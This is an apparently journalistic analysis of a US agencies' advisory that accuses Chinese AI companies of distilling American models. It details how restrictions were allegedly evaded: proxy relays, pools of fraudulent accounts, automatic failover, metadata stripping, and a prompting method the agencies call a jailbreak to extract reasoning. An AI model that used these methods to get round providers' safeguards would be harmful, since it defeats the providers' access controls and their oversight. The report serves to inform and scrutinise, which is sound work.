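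The agencies accuse Z.AI of distilling billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 data by mid-2026. SecureWorld adds that the purpose was to develop chain-of-thought reasoning. Because both American models are recent, this is among the most recent allegations in the advisory, along with the one about Fable 5 and K3.

One billion tokens is about as much text as 7,500 novels, but it would cost only $50,000 even at the list price of Claude Fable, the most expensive Anthropic model compared in Fortune's July article on K3, which gives the price as $50 per million output tokens. Ten billion would cost $500,000, well under one per cent of Z.AI's revenue for the previous year. The agencies use "billions of tokens" both for Z.AI and for the total that all six companies extracted, so their wording doesn't show Z.AI's share.

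Neither SecureWorld nor CyberInsider names a GLM model that benefited. Candidates include GLM-5.2, if Z.AI had the data early enough; GLM-5.3-Flash, which Z.AI launched in August; and GLM-5.5, the next flagship, which Constantin describes as running late in November. Without knowing which model the agencies mean, an outsider can't compare it with GPT-5.5 or look for a jump in reasoning ability at the right time.

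Less than two weeks before the advisory, Z.AI said that Chinese-made chips had handled every request during a test of GLM-5.3-Flash, Yicai Global reported. This claim of independence covers only the hardware that ran the finished model, not whose answers the model learned from.

### What the agencies say about the Chinese government

The agencies mention the Chinese government's role in two sentences. In the executive summary, they write that the six companies extracted data likely "with Chinese government awareness". In the attribution section, they write that China's AI sector has turned to a "comprehensive distillation strategy" to close the gap with American models, likely "with the knowledge of the Chinese government".

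The second sentence is broader than the first, covering the whole AI sector rather than six companies. The agencies attribute the "strategy" to the sector, not the government, though they say the government probably knew about it. They don't say in either sentence that officials ordered, paid for or helped with the campaigns. They also don't identify which officials knew or when they found out.

SecureWorld treats the claim about awareness as an inference and notes that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction or coordination. CyberScoop describes the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by leaders in Beijing. That is a stronger claim than either of the agencies' two sentences, because a government can be aware of a practice without choosing to encourage it, whether because it disapproves or because it doesn't care.

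The strength of the claim also depends on the date, though the agencies use the same "likely" for both 2024 and 2026. Chinese officials almost certainly knew of the allegations after Anthropic's accusations in February 2026 and the State Department's reported complaint in April, though they may not have believed them. It is a much stronger claim that they were aware in late 2024, when the agencies say the campaigns began. They would have had to learn of the distillation before any of the American complaints of 2026, presumably from the companies themselves or through their own monitoring.

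## How are the companies said to have reached models closed to China?

Anthropic, citing national security, does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. OpenAI stopped serving API requests from mainland China in July 2024. Much of the advisory concerns how the six companies allegedly got around such restrictions.

Anthropic's checks are the strictest, according to Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab who studies the Chinese market for American models. A new customer needs a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in China or another unsupported region. Before then, a Chinese-backed firm abroad could keep its API access. According to the agencies' dates, DeepSeek's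 alleged extraction for R1 and V3 ended before this rule took effect.

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking for a government photo ID and a live selfie from users whose accounts show signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country. But Qian writes that she can still use Claude from mainland China without showing ID, through a connection that makes her appear to be in Singapore. Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person that month, and Qian hints that such connections help explain this.

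China has its own barriers, including its national internet filter and a rule that AI services must register and pass a security assessment. Qian says most resellers of American models ignore the rule without punishment, and that Beijing isn't especially motivated to stop developers from using those models. But officials could tolerate resale without knowing about distillation, so this adds only a little support to the agencies' claim of government awareness.

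### The route of a request

If an engineer at one of the six companies wanted Claude to solve ten thousand programming problems, the agencies say, the engineer's software would send the requests to a central routing system that handles several providers' models in the same way. This system lets the company change accounts, models and paths for everyone at once, without engineers rewriting their programs, but it does not by itself hide anything from Anthropic.

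The NSA, CISA and FBI describe four paths the system can then use to send each request. If the request goes directly to the provider's API, the provider sees the account and the network address, so the distiller needs an account in someone else's name. If it goes through a cloud company that offers the model, that company holds the customer's details, and the provider relies on it to notice a false customer. A third path is through an aggregator, which combines requests from many customers and, according to the agencies, automatically obscures information about who sent them.

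The fourth path is a transfer station, a gray-market proxy that resells access to American models. Its operator pools accounts and gives customers their own keys, as Markovic explains in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (2026). The provider can see the proxy but not the customers or their location. However, the operator can read every prompt and answer, including those of a distiller hiding from Anthropic this way.

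The agencies say the companies also use software that automatically removes identifying metadata, the information that accompanies the text of a request. In February, Anthropic used metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. Removing it doesn't hide the prompts, which the model has to process, so a provider can still check them for suspicious patterns.

When a provider blocks one path, the routing system automatically switches to another, which the agencies call "failover". The clearest example is in Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which says Alibaba had two main pools of fraudulent accounts. The first contained nearly 5,000, with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet lines. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of the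 accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and the electronics company Xiaomi, which suggests that rival companies used the same resellers.

A larger pool of accounts also makes each one less conspicuous. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign allegedly produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Anthropic says Moonshot used 5,380 accounts over ten days to forward almost 300,000 requests from customers who thought they were using Kimi. Spread evenly, that is fewer than six requests per account per day, which could easily pass for one person's use.

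### Why resold access is cheap

An ordinary reseller buys at the official price and adds a margin, but Qian found that transfer stations usually charge about one yuan (roughly 14 cents) for a dollar's worth of tokens. Lenhard (2026) reports even lower prices in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60. Of the 49 resellers Lenhard tracked, the cheapest had a median discount of 97.8%.

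Such prices also put pressure on Chinese developers. According to *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, well-regarded resellers offered Claude Opus 4.8 for $7.50 per million output tokens, while Z.AI's GLM-5.2 cost $4.20. Many customers might pay the extra $3.30 for the American model.

Some of the discount comes from exploiting the providers' offers. Qian lists free credit for new accounts, unused allowances bought from other customers, and corporate or educational discounts. Some resellers also use stolen credit cards or API keys, so they pay almost nothing and the victims are billed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims with fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars and an underground market in credentials for language models. Qian could not establish how much of the Chinese supply is stolen.

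Resellers can also cheat their customers. A buyer who selects an expensive Claude model may get answers from a cheaper one, or from a Chinese model under Claude's name. Qian reports that researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany audited 17 proxies and found widespread substitution. On one medical test, a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37%, while Gemini 2.5 scored almost 84% through Google's official API.

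Getting the wrong model from a reseller is a bigger problem for a distiller than for a hobbyist, who only loses some money. The distiller's student model would be trained on a weaker model's answers, perhaps even those of an older Chinese model. A company that buys from resellers therefore has a reason to test the answers before training on them. The agencies say the Chinese companies have "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect providers' countermeasures, and the same tests could catch a dishonest reseller.

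### Shared subscriptions and StepFun's accounts

The agencies also say the companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. API customers pay for each token, whereas subscribers pay a flat fee to use the model up to a limit. The more of this allowance subscribers use, the less each token costs.

One Claude plan costs $200 a month, according to Qian. Suppose, for illustration, that its limit allows work that would cost $2,000 through the API. A programmer who uses a fifth of the allowance gets $400 worth of work for $200, paying 50 cents for each dollar's worth. Five such programmers sharing the plan would use the full allowance and pay 10 cents for each dollar's worth. Flat prices are profitable when most subscribers leave much of their allowance unused, but people sharing an account leave very little.

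StepFun allegedly got round rate limits, which cap how much one account can request in a given time, by automatically spreading requests across its pools of employee accounts. Paganini (2026) adds in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* that the pools let StepFun increase its daily spending as the operation grew. So StepFun was apparently paying for at least some of its access, and the pools gave it more capacity as well as a lower price.

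Sharing accounts doesn't prove distillation, since a software company might pool subscriptions to pay for fewer plans. Automatically spreading requests across accounts is more suspicious because it shows that the users needed more than a single account allowed, but a large programming team could have the same need.

### Who else uses the transfer stations

Qian argues that the White House and Anthropic are wrong to treat the proxy market as something a few Chinese AI companies built for distillation. Its customers include students, professors, programmers, hobbyists, and businesses that put American models into their own products. Many want a better model than they can get legally, or a lower price.

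The supply chain also extends beyond a handful of AI companies. Some merchants register accounts in bulk, while others supply phone numbers, payment cards or false identities. Qian says agents recruit people in poorer countries to complete selfie checks in person, although she bases this partly on informal conversations. Few participants run more than one or two parts of the chain. A provider can therefore close one transfer station without affecting the account merchants or the demand, and a replacement can appear within hours.

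Anthropic had acknowledged some of these other customers in February, when it described a commercial proxy network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. It said the network mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' traffic, which made the distillation harder to find.

The proxy software also has lawful uses. Companies typically use such proxies to store answers for reuse and spend less on tokens, according to Cimpanu (2026) in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*. Willison (2026) calls two popular programs legitimate products for spreading requests across a set of accounts. He says that buyers in the resale market want cheap tokens and a way around regional limits, and that only some collect data for distillation.

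The security firm Team Cymru tried to measure the market with eight days of internet scans. It confirmed 10,867 relays (also called transfer stations) and later raised the count above 80,000, Markovic reports. The relays were spread across 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. In one American cluster, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays and uploaded about 14 terabytes in eight days.

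Seventeen relays sent data directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. Team Cymru said the volume could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but it could not read the prompts or answers and did not confirm any distillation. The ratio fits ordinary programming at least as well as it fits distillation. A coding assistant often sends the model whole files and the earlier conversation with each request, and may get only a few lines back. A distiller who wanted long written-out reasoning would expect to download more.

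Even very heavy use can have a purpose other than distillation. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that accessed Claude through resellers and ran more than 4,700 fake personas to deceive lonely people on dating apps. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for these personas in two weeks, nearly six times the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Xiaomi's distillation campaign over 20 days.

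### Buying other people's conversations

A company can also distil Claude without contacting Anthropic, by using records kept by transfer stations. These resellers can store their customers' prompts and Claude's answers, which for programmers may include long attempts at real problems and code that someone has checked. Qian says several Chinese developers described cheap access as a way to attract customers and the records as the real source of profit. If so, a reseller could afford to charge less than it pays for access. Qian could not verify how widely operators sell the records, or to whom, but collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear origin circulate openly online.

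Anthropic later alleged that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company not among the advisory's six, had trained on conversations bought from data vendors, which got them from applications and routing services that had recorded their users. Regional restrictions and identity checks don't stop such a buyer, because it needs no account and sends no requests. The provider sees only the original users' requests, which may look normal because they came from ordinary use.

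Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of running a proxy service through a shell company to collect users' conversations for training. The evidence it gives for this purpose is that the service sells only Anthropic and OpenAI models, not MiniMax's own. That is weak evidence, since a reseller in China has a commercial reason to specialise in models that customers can't buy directly. Anthropic doesn't explain how it connected the shell company to MiniMax.

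### How the agencies classify the methods

MITRE ATLAS groups techniques by attack stage, and the agencies' classification runs from preparing resources to taking data out, according to SecureWorld. The agencies treat transfer stations as infrastructure that the companies acquire in advance. ATLAS already has an entry for this, "AI Service Proxies", which PromptRiskDB reproduces. According to the entry, distillation is one use of such proxies, and mixed traffic makes malicious activity difficult to detect.

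The agencies classify the use of fraudulent accounts as a form of API access. They point to accounts with similar registration and payment details, and to frequent switching between models. They also take MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours as a sign that it was monitoring Anthropic's releases and had infrastructure ready. But if MiniMax had a central routing system, the switch might have required little more than changing the model's name in one place, and many ordinary customers also try a new model on its first day.

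The agencies say ATLAS lacks four groups of techniques:

- evading regional restrictions and subscription limits, including by running premium subscriptions in bulk across account pools
- routing requests to many models and providers through one central system
- removing identifying metadata automatically
- choosing among paths systematically to reduce costs

In a passage that Paganini quotes, the agencies say these techniques show "significant organizational investment" and distinguish the campaigns from "opportunistic exploitation". The claim about investment is plausible, because a company doesn't need a routing system with automatic failover for a few experiments. But central routing and cost control are also standard features of software that businesses use to manage AI models, which may be why they don't appear in a catalogue of attacks. Evading regional restrictions and stripping metadata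 are better evidence of concealment, though a programmer in Shanghai who only wanted help with code would also have reason to do both.

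## What are they said to have extracted, and how does it train another model?

Whichever path a request takes, the distiller gets back the model's output. The agencies mostly sort this output by subject, such as coding or legal work. Its form also matters for training, because a student model learns something different from a finished answer than from a worked solution or a score.

| What the distiller collects | What goes into the teacher | What comes out | Where the student's training uses it |
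|---|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer pairs | A question or instruction | A finished answer | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Chains of thought | A problem and a request for the working | The reasoning steps and the answer | Supervised fine-tuning, often before reinforcement learning |
| Agent records | A task and a set of tools | Thoughts and actions, which software saves along with their results | Supervised fine-tuning |
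| Scores | An answer, usually the student's, and marking criteria | A score, sometimes with reasons | Reinforcement learning |
| Practice tasks | A description of the skill | New problems for the student to attempt | Reinforcement learning |

Anthropic said in February that distillers wanted either good answers to train a model on directly or tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained attempts the tasks itself, so its training data doesn't have to include Claude's solutions.

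Question-and-answer pairs are the easiest to collect, and they suit skills that show in the answer itself, such as the tone of a customer service reply. But the answers vary in quality, so distillers check them. Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes researchers at Xidian University who took eight answers to each question from OpenAI's InstructGPT and corrected the weaker ones by hand. A team at Guizhou Minzu University kept only the GPT-3.5 answers that agreed with one another. This method needs no answer key, but it can keep a wrong answer if the model repeats the same mistake.

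Such work is widespread. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and describes increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output.

### Why reasoning is worth more than answers

Suppose a coat costs $60 after a 20% discount, and the student model must find the original price. If the training example contains only "$75", the student learns the answer to that question and little else. If the example also includes the steps, the student learns that $60 is 80% of the original price, so it should divide 60 by 0.8. The same steps work for other discounts. Writing out the steps also helps the finished model, because it can build on what it has already written.

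In *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) write the teacher's output as y = [r; a], where r is the reasoning and a is the answer that follows it. The student learns to predict both. According to *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), the usual filter keeps only the examples whose final answer matches a known correct one.

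*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) measured how much a teacher model's reasoning adds when training a student model. The researchers trained students on records of the teacher using websites. The student completed 41.5% of the test tasks when the records included the teacher's full reasoning, and 33.6% when they included none. Truncated reasoning was worse than none. The score fell to 31.0% when the researchers cut each passage off at 500 characters, and to 26.8% at 250 characters. They suggest that the student learned to break off in the middle of a thought.

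They also tried a teacher with a larger thinking budget, and its student reached only 24.4%. They attribute this to the teacher doing more of its reasoning internally and showing less of it. This is weaker evidence than the other comparisons, because a different thinking budget can change more than how much reasoning is visible.

Training on short answers can even do harm. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) explains that when a model already reasons at length, fine-tuning it on short answers trains it to stop doing so.

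This gives providers a commercial reason to hide the chain of thought or show only a summary, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* says they typically do. Rivals then get poorer training data, but honest customers, who still get the answer, can't check the full working either. Cheung adds that reasoning is among the most expensive abilities to develop and the one in which American laboratories lead most clearly.

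### How DeepSeek allegedly obtained reasoning

The agencies say DeepSeek prompted American models to write out their internal reasoning step by step, despite the providers' restrictions. According to SecureWorld, the agencies classify this as a jailbreak and say that reasoning data teaches a student model methods as well as facts.

Anthropic gave a more precise description in February, saying that DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write that reasoning out. The resulting text is an explanation written after the fact. It isn't necessarily the hidden chain of thought, because Claude may have reached the answer another way.

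It could still be good training data. Yu and colleagues cite research in which teacher models that reasoned directly towards an answer were more useful than those that explored many branches. But a tidy explanation leaves out the mistakes in the reasoning, and other work they cite suggests these may help a student model learn to check itself and backtrack.

This also limits what a provider can achieve by hiding the original reasoning. Students, programmers and many other customers ask models to explain their answers, and a provider that blocked those explanations would make its model much less useful.

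The Frontier Model Forum describes another method, in which the distiller submits a chain of thought and asks the teacher to criticise and improve it. If the chain came from the student, the teacher's correction addresses the student's own mistakes. The Forum says people also use each of these methods for harmless purposes.

### A programming task from start to finish

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a thought and an action, such as opening a file. Software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then chooses the next action. A saved record of this process is called a trajectory.

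For example, a shop's program might charge $5 for shipping on orders under $50 and nothing on larger ones. To make a training task, the distiller deletes the condition, so every order is charged $5. A test that checks for free shipping on an $80 order now fails. The distiller gives Claude the broken program and a bug report that large orders are being charged for shipping.

In one attempt, Claude finds the function, restores the condition and runs the tests, which all pass. In another, it removes the shipping charge. The $80 order is now right, but a test with a $20 order fails. The distiller keeps the first record and throws away the second. In fine-tuning, the student is given the bug report and learns to predict Claude's first thought and action. It is then given the result of that action and learns to predict the next step, and so on to the end of the record.

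*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure in full. The teacher was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the student was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. Most of the researchers were at Stanford or Princeton, but one worked on Alibaba's Qwen team, so a company in the advisory took part in openly published distillation of Claude.

1. They broke working code from 128 Python projects in about 50,000 ways, keeping a change only if it made at least one test fail. This cost $1,360, including the bug reports.
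2. Claude made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the tasks, with a limit of 75 steps and $2 per attempt.
3. The tests passed in 6,457 attempts, or 36%. The researchers discarded the others, then kept at most three records of any one task, because tasks that Claude solved repeatedly made the student worse. This left 5,016 records.
4. They fine-tuned the Qwen model on those records.

The student's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, rose from 6.8% to 40.2%. Claude scored 58.2% with the same agent software. Both results are low by current standards. *Software Engineering LLMs* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) cites scores above 96% for leading models, including one of DeepSeek's. But the procedure is still in use, and it was cheap, since the $2 limit kept the cost of Claude's attempts to at most about $36,000.

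The tests let a distiller reject bad solutions automatically, which would include some that a provider had weakened on purpose. They don't check how the teacher reached a solution, so a clumsy or lucky one also passes. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) compares this filter with a more careful way of constructing the records. With the same teacher and training, the more careful method raised the student's score by up to 10.8 percentage points. The result therefore depends on the distiller's own engineering as well as on the choice of teacher.

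### How many examples a student needs

Yu and colleagues reviewed the research and found that fewer than 1,000 carefully chosen examples were often enough to train a model to reason. In one extreme case, ten examples substantially improved a model's reasoning even though their content was corrupted.

Researchers disagree about what the student learns from so little data. Ten corrupted examples can hardly teach mathematics, so they probably teach the student to write out long, orderly reasoning using knowledge it already had. Other studies in the review suggest that fine-tuning can teach new abilities. Some models solved problems they had repeatedly failed to solve before, and some combined simple skills to solve harder problems. Weak models often struggle to learn from long chains of thought, so a company that already has a strong model could get more from a small stolen data set than a company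 without one.

For programming agents, published data sets range from hundreds of records to hundreds of thousands:

- Yang and colleagues also trained their 32-billion-parameter student on just 500 records from older Claude and GPT models. It scored 28.2%, against 40.2% with 5,016 records from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The better teacher may explain part of that difference.
- *SWE-Next* (2026) used 3,700 selected records from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini.
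- Ebrahimi and colleagues added 4,572 records to the training of a company's in-house model, which more than 100,000 developers use. The tasks involved reorganising code without changing what it does, and most were simple renamings. The records contained 72.5 million tokens, equal to 0.46% of the model's earlier coding data. The model gained 18 points on a test of such reorganising and about 5 on SWE-bench Verified, but results were mixed when it had to write a program from scratch.
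- *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) used 300,000 records in which the teacher could not run the code, plus 13,200 in which it could.

One record can take dozens of exchanges, which helps explain why a company would want millions of exchanges even though a few thousand records can make such a difference. In the smaller SWE-HERO set, most records contained 20 to 60 turns.

Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026 to Alibaba-affiliated operators, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by the American think tank SCSP. The campaign's alleged targets included software engineering and long tasks. If every exchange was one turn of a programming attempt, attempts averaged 40 turns, and 36% passed their tests, as in *SWE-smith*, the campaign would have produced about 260,000 usable records, somewhat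 fewer than the SWE-ZERO set. The real number could be very different, since nobody outside the company knows how Alibaba used the exchanges, but the total is consistent with one large training set for a programming agent.

### The teacher as judge

The scores for reinforcement learning can come from running tests on code or checking mathematics answers against known ones. These methods are not much use for a legal memo or a short story, but a stronger model can score those.

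Anthropic said DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, which are lists of criteria such as accuracy and clarity. Suppose the model being trained writes four answers to the same question and Claude scores them 9, 6, 5 and 4, for an average of 6. One common training method makes the model more likely to give the first answer, which scored above average, and less likely to give the last two, which scored below it. The second answer is average, so it has no effect. After many rounds, the model tends to write answers that Claude would score highly.

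The distiller can ask Claude for a score every time, which requires access throughout training, or it can collect enough scores to train its own reward model and then stop querying Claude. Either way, the student also learns Claude's scoring mistakes. If Claude tends to give longer answers higher marks, the student will learn to write longer answers.

The agencies list legal work, coaching and creative writing among the abilities DeepSeek sought. A model that judges answers would be useful for all three, so DeepSeek could plausibly have used Claude that way. It could also have trained on Claude's ordinary answers in those subjects.

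The Frontier Model Forum describes distillers asking a judge model to explain its criteria, how it finds errors and how much weight it gives to each. That explanation is a chain of thought, which they can also use for supervised fine-tuning. In another method, the distiller trains a separate model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The student then trains until that model can no longer tell them apart.

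### The move to a new Claude model within 24 hours

Writing about the advisory for Security Affairs, Paganini names Moonshot as the company that made this switch, while SecureWorld and CyberInsider name MiniMax. In February, Anthropic, which saw the traffic, attributed the switch to MiniMax and reported nothing similar about Moonshot, so Paganini almost certainly confused the two.

A distiller has good reason to switch quickly when a better teacher model becomes available. Its tasks and tests are already prepared, so it can run the same programming problems through the new model and expect more of the solutions to pass. It can also try problems that the previous model never solved. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model. It may have left the rest on the older one to finish work already under way, or because the older model was good enough for easier tasks.

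The 24 hours cover only the start of data collection. MiniMax would still have had to filter the new answers and train on them. Anthropic did not say whether MiniMax used any of them to train the model it was then preparing to release.

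## How good is the evidence for the accusations?

To prove that a developer distilled another company's model, an accuser must show that someone collected that model's answers, that the developer was responsible for collecting them, and that it trained its own model on them. The agencies assert all of this for each company but publish little that an outsider could check.

### What the agencies published

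The accusations consist of company names, approximate dates, and lists of models and abilities. The NSA, CISA and FBI include no request logs, account data, network addresses or sample prompts, and they do not give the number of requests for any one company. They also do not explain how they connected the traffic to the companies or say how confident they are in each case. Readers cannot tell whether the evidence against StepFun, for example, is much weaker or much stronger than the evidence against DeepSeek.

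The advisory expresses doubt only about the Chinese government's awareness, which it calls "likely". In American intelligence reports, that word conventionally means a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. The document it cites against DeepSeek is the company's own technical report on V3, the source of the $5.6 million training cost. SecureWorld notes that the advisory uses that figure against DeepSeek without offering its own estimate.

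Advisories about hacking often list network addresses and file names so that other organisations can search their own records for them. In its September report, Anthropic published such details for the dating-app scam but not for the distillation campaigns. There are good reasons to withhold them. A distiller that learned which signals had exposed it would change them, and an intelligence agency might reveal a source. But whatever the reason, withholding the details leaves readers less able to check the accusations.

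### How a provider can identify a company

A provider sees how a customer registered and paid, where the connection came from, and the full text of every request. Anthropic says it uses metadata and irregular activity to find accounts in proxy networks, then tries to attribute the whole group to an organisation before acting, instead of banning accounts one at a time.

If 3,000 accounts have different names and payment cards, but every request begins with the same paragraph telling Claude to write its reasoning between two particular tags, that is good evidence that one piece of software controls the accounts. Anthropic says Alibaba's software inserted a fixed prompt of this kind. But the shared paragraph doesn't show who owns the software. To find that out, the provider needs the operator to make a mistake, such as connecting from the company's office or including the name of an internal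 project in a prompt.

Programmers make such slips easily because a coding assistant has to read their files. According to Anthropic, SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Code like that would normally show where the data came from and which model it was for. Anthropic also says that Z.AI's employees switched from Fable to an older Claude model, and to another American company's model, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic doesn't explain how it knows their motive. Network data can't reveal it, so the employees may have discussed it in their prompts.

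Anthropic also says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic could test this directly by sending Moonshot's official service a request containing a random string of letters, then searching its own logs for that string. If the string appeared in requests from a fraudulent account, that account would almost certainly be carrying Moonshot's traffic. Anthropic does not say whether it ran such a test.

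A provider usually can't see what happens to an answer after sending it. The buyer might train on it, use it to compare models, or put it in a product. An intelligence agency can learn more by intercepting messages or recruiting an employee, and the FBI can demand records from American cloud companies. Some of the government's claims seem to need that kind of access. When Kratsios accused Moonshot in July, he described an internal platform that switched access methods to avoid detection, according to Shopifreaks' *White House tech policy chief accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Traffic that keeps changing its route might suggest such a platform, but confirming that Moonshot has one would take information from inside the company.

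### The DeepSeek list and the calendar

Release dates are one part of the advisory that anyone can check. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. In order of release, the American models and DeepSeek's own look like this:

| Release | American models on the list | DeepSeek's models |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | |
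| July 2024 | "GPT-4 Mini", if this means GPT-4o mini | |
| 26 December 2024 | | V3 |
| 20 January 2025 | | R1 |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 | |
| 24 March 2025 | | V3-0324, an update |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, and "GPT-4 Nano", if this means GPT-4.1 nano | |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | |
| 28 May 2025 | | R1-0528, an update |
| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 | |
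| 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | |
| 21 August 2025 | | V3.1 |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2-Exp |
| 1 December 2025 | | V3.2 |

Nine of the twelve models listed came out after R1, so they can't have helped to train the original R1 or V3. The other three are all from the GPT-4 family. OpenAI's o1, the best-known reasoning model before R1, is not on the list, although the agencies say DeepSeek was seeking reasoning capabilities.

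Counting later versions resolves part of the timing problem. DeepSeek could have used Claude 3.7 for V3-0324 or R1-0528, and the Gemini previews for R1-0528. V3.1 came out two weeks after GPT-5, which left a little time for some final training. But DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp on the same day that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the Sonnet 4.5 entry makes sense only if "V3" includes V3.2, released in December 2025.

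Even then, the stated period is wrong. Grok 4 fits "mid-2025" if the term is read loosely, and GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 fit if it is read very loosely, but nobody outside Anthropic's early testing could have distilled Sonnet 4.5 before the end of September. The agencies also describe R1 as released in early 2025 and dispute a cost figure that applies to the first V3, so they were evidently referring to the original models in at least part of the accusation.

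The MiniMax accusation has a similar problem. MiniMax released M2 in late October 2025, about three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, one of the models M2 was allegedly distilled from. A December update to M2 could explain the discrepancy. StepFun's list has no such problem, because all nine models on it were on sale during the period the agencies give.

These mistakes could come from careless editing. Someone may have merged evidence from several periods under one pair of dates, which would not affect the underlying evidence. The agencies may instead have obtained a list of the models that a company's routing system offered its engineers. That would explain some of the odd entries, such as the apparent duplicate "Nano Banana" on Moonshot's list. It would show which models the engineers could access, but not which ones they used for training.

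### An open model on Moonshot's list

GPT-oss-20b raises a different question about where the agencies got their information. OpenAI released the model in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, including commercially. Anyone who redistributes it must keep the licence and copyright notices. The licence doesn't forbid using the model's answers to train a competitor.

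If Moonshot ran GPT-oss-20b on its own machines, OpenAI would have no record of the requests, so the agencies must have learned of them from somebody else. Moonshot might also have used a copy hosted by a cloud company or an aggregator, which would have records of them.

The list also includes GPT-3, although the agencies date the campaign from "at least mid-2025" and OpenAI had shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024. The agencies may mean GPT-3.5, a later model that was still available, or they may have included data that Moonshot collected much earlier.

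### DeepSeek's account of its training data

DeepSeek has published far more about how it trained V3 and R1 than the agencies have about the alleged distillation. In its technical report on V3, the company says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens of text and then fine-tuned it on about 1.5 million examples. It says the reasoning examples came from an internal version of R1. For creative writing, role play and simple questions, an older DeepSeek model wrote the answers and people checked them. The agencies say DeepSeek took some of these same abilities from American models, so the two accounts conflict directly.

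DeepSeek also says in that report that the $5.6 million covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments, including those on data. Some readers missed this warning and took the figure for the whole cost of V3. The warning does not mention paying for or stealing American models' answers.

The peer-reviewed paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, describes an experiment that bears on where R1's reasoning came from. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by giving the V3 base model problems with checkable answers and using reinforcement learning to reward correct solutions in the right format. The model saw no worked examples at this stage. Its score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to more than 70%, and it began to write longer reasoning and check its own work.

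For R1 itself, the researchers added a few thousand examples of more readable reasoning, ran reinforcement learning again, and fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning examples, which DeepSeek says its own models generated. A final round of reinforcement learning followed.

Other laboratories have since taught models to reason in much the same way, which makes it believable that DeepSeek did not need OpenAI's reasoning. But peer review can't rule out copying, because referees don't search trillions of tokens of training data for text by Claude or GPT. R1-Zero is also no defence against the charges about legal work, coaching or creative writing, where there is seldom a correct solution to reward, and a paper from 2025 can't show what DeepSeek did in 2026.

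### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had developed the model through large-scale, covert distillation of Claude Fable 5. He also accused the company of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow reported that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs were used to develop K3, and that AI researchers disagreed about whether the release dates left enough time for the distillation.

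Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, supported Kratsios and called the alleged distillation a "heist". Shopifreaks reports that Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, thanked Kratsios and described adversarial distillation as industrial espionage. Neither remark added evidence about K3.

The best-known reply came from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Xian wrote that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so for the accusation to be true, Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS".

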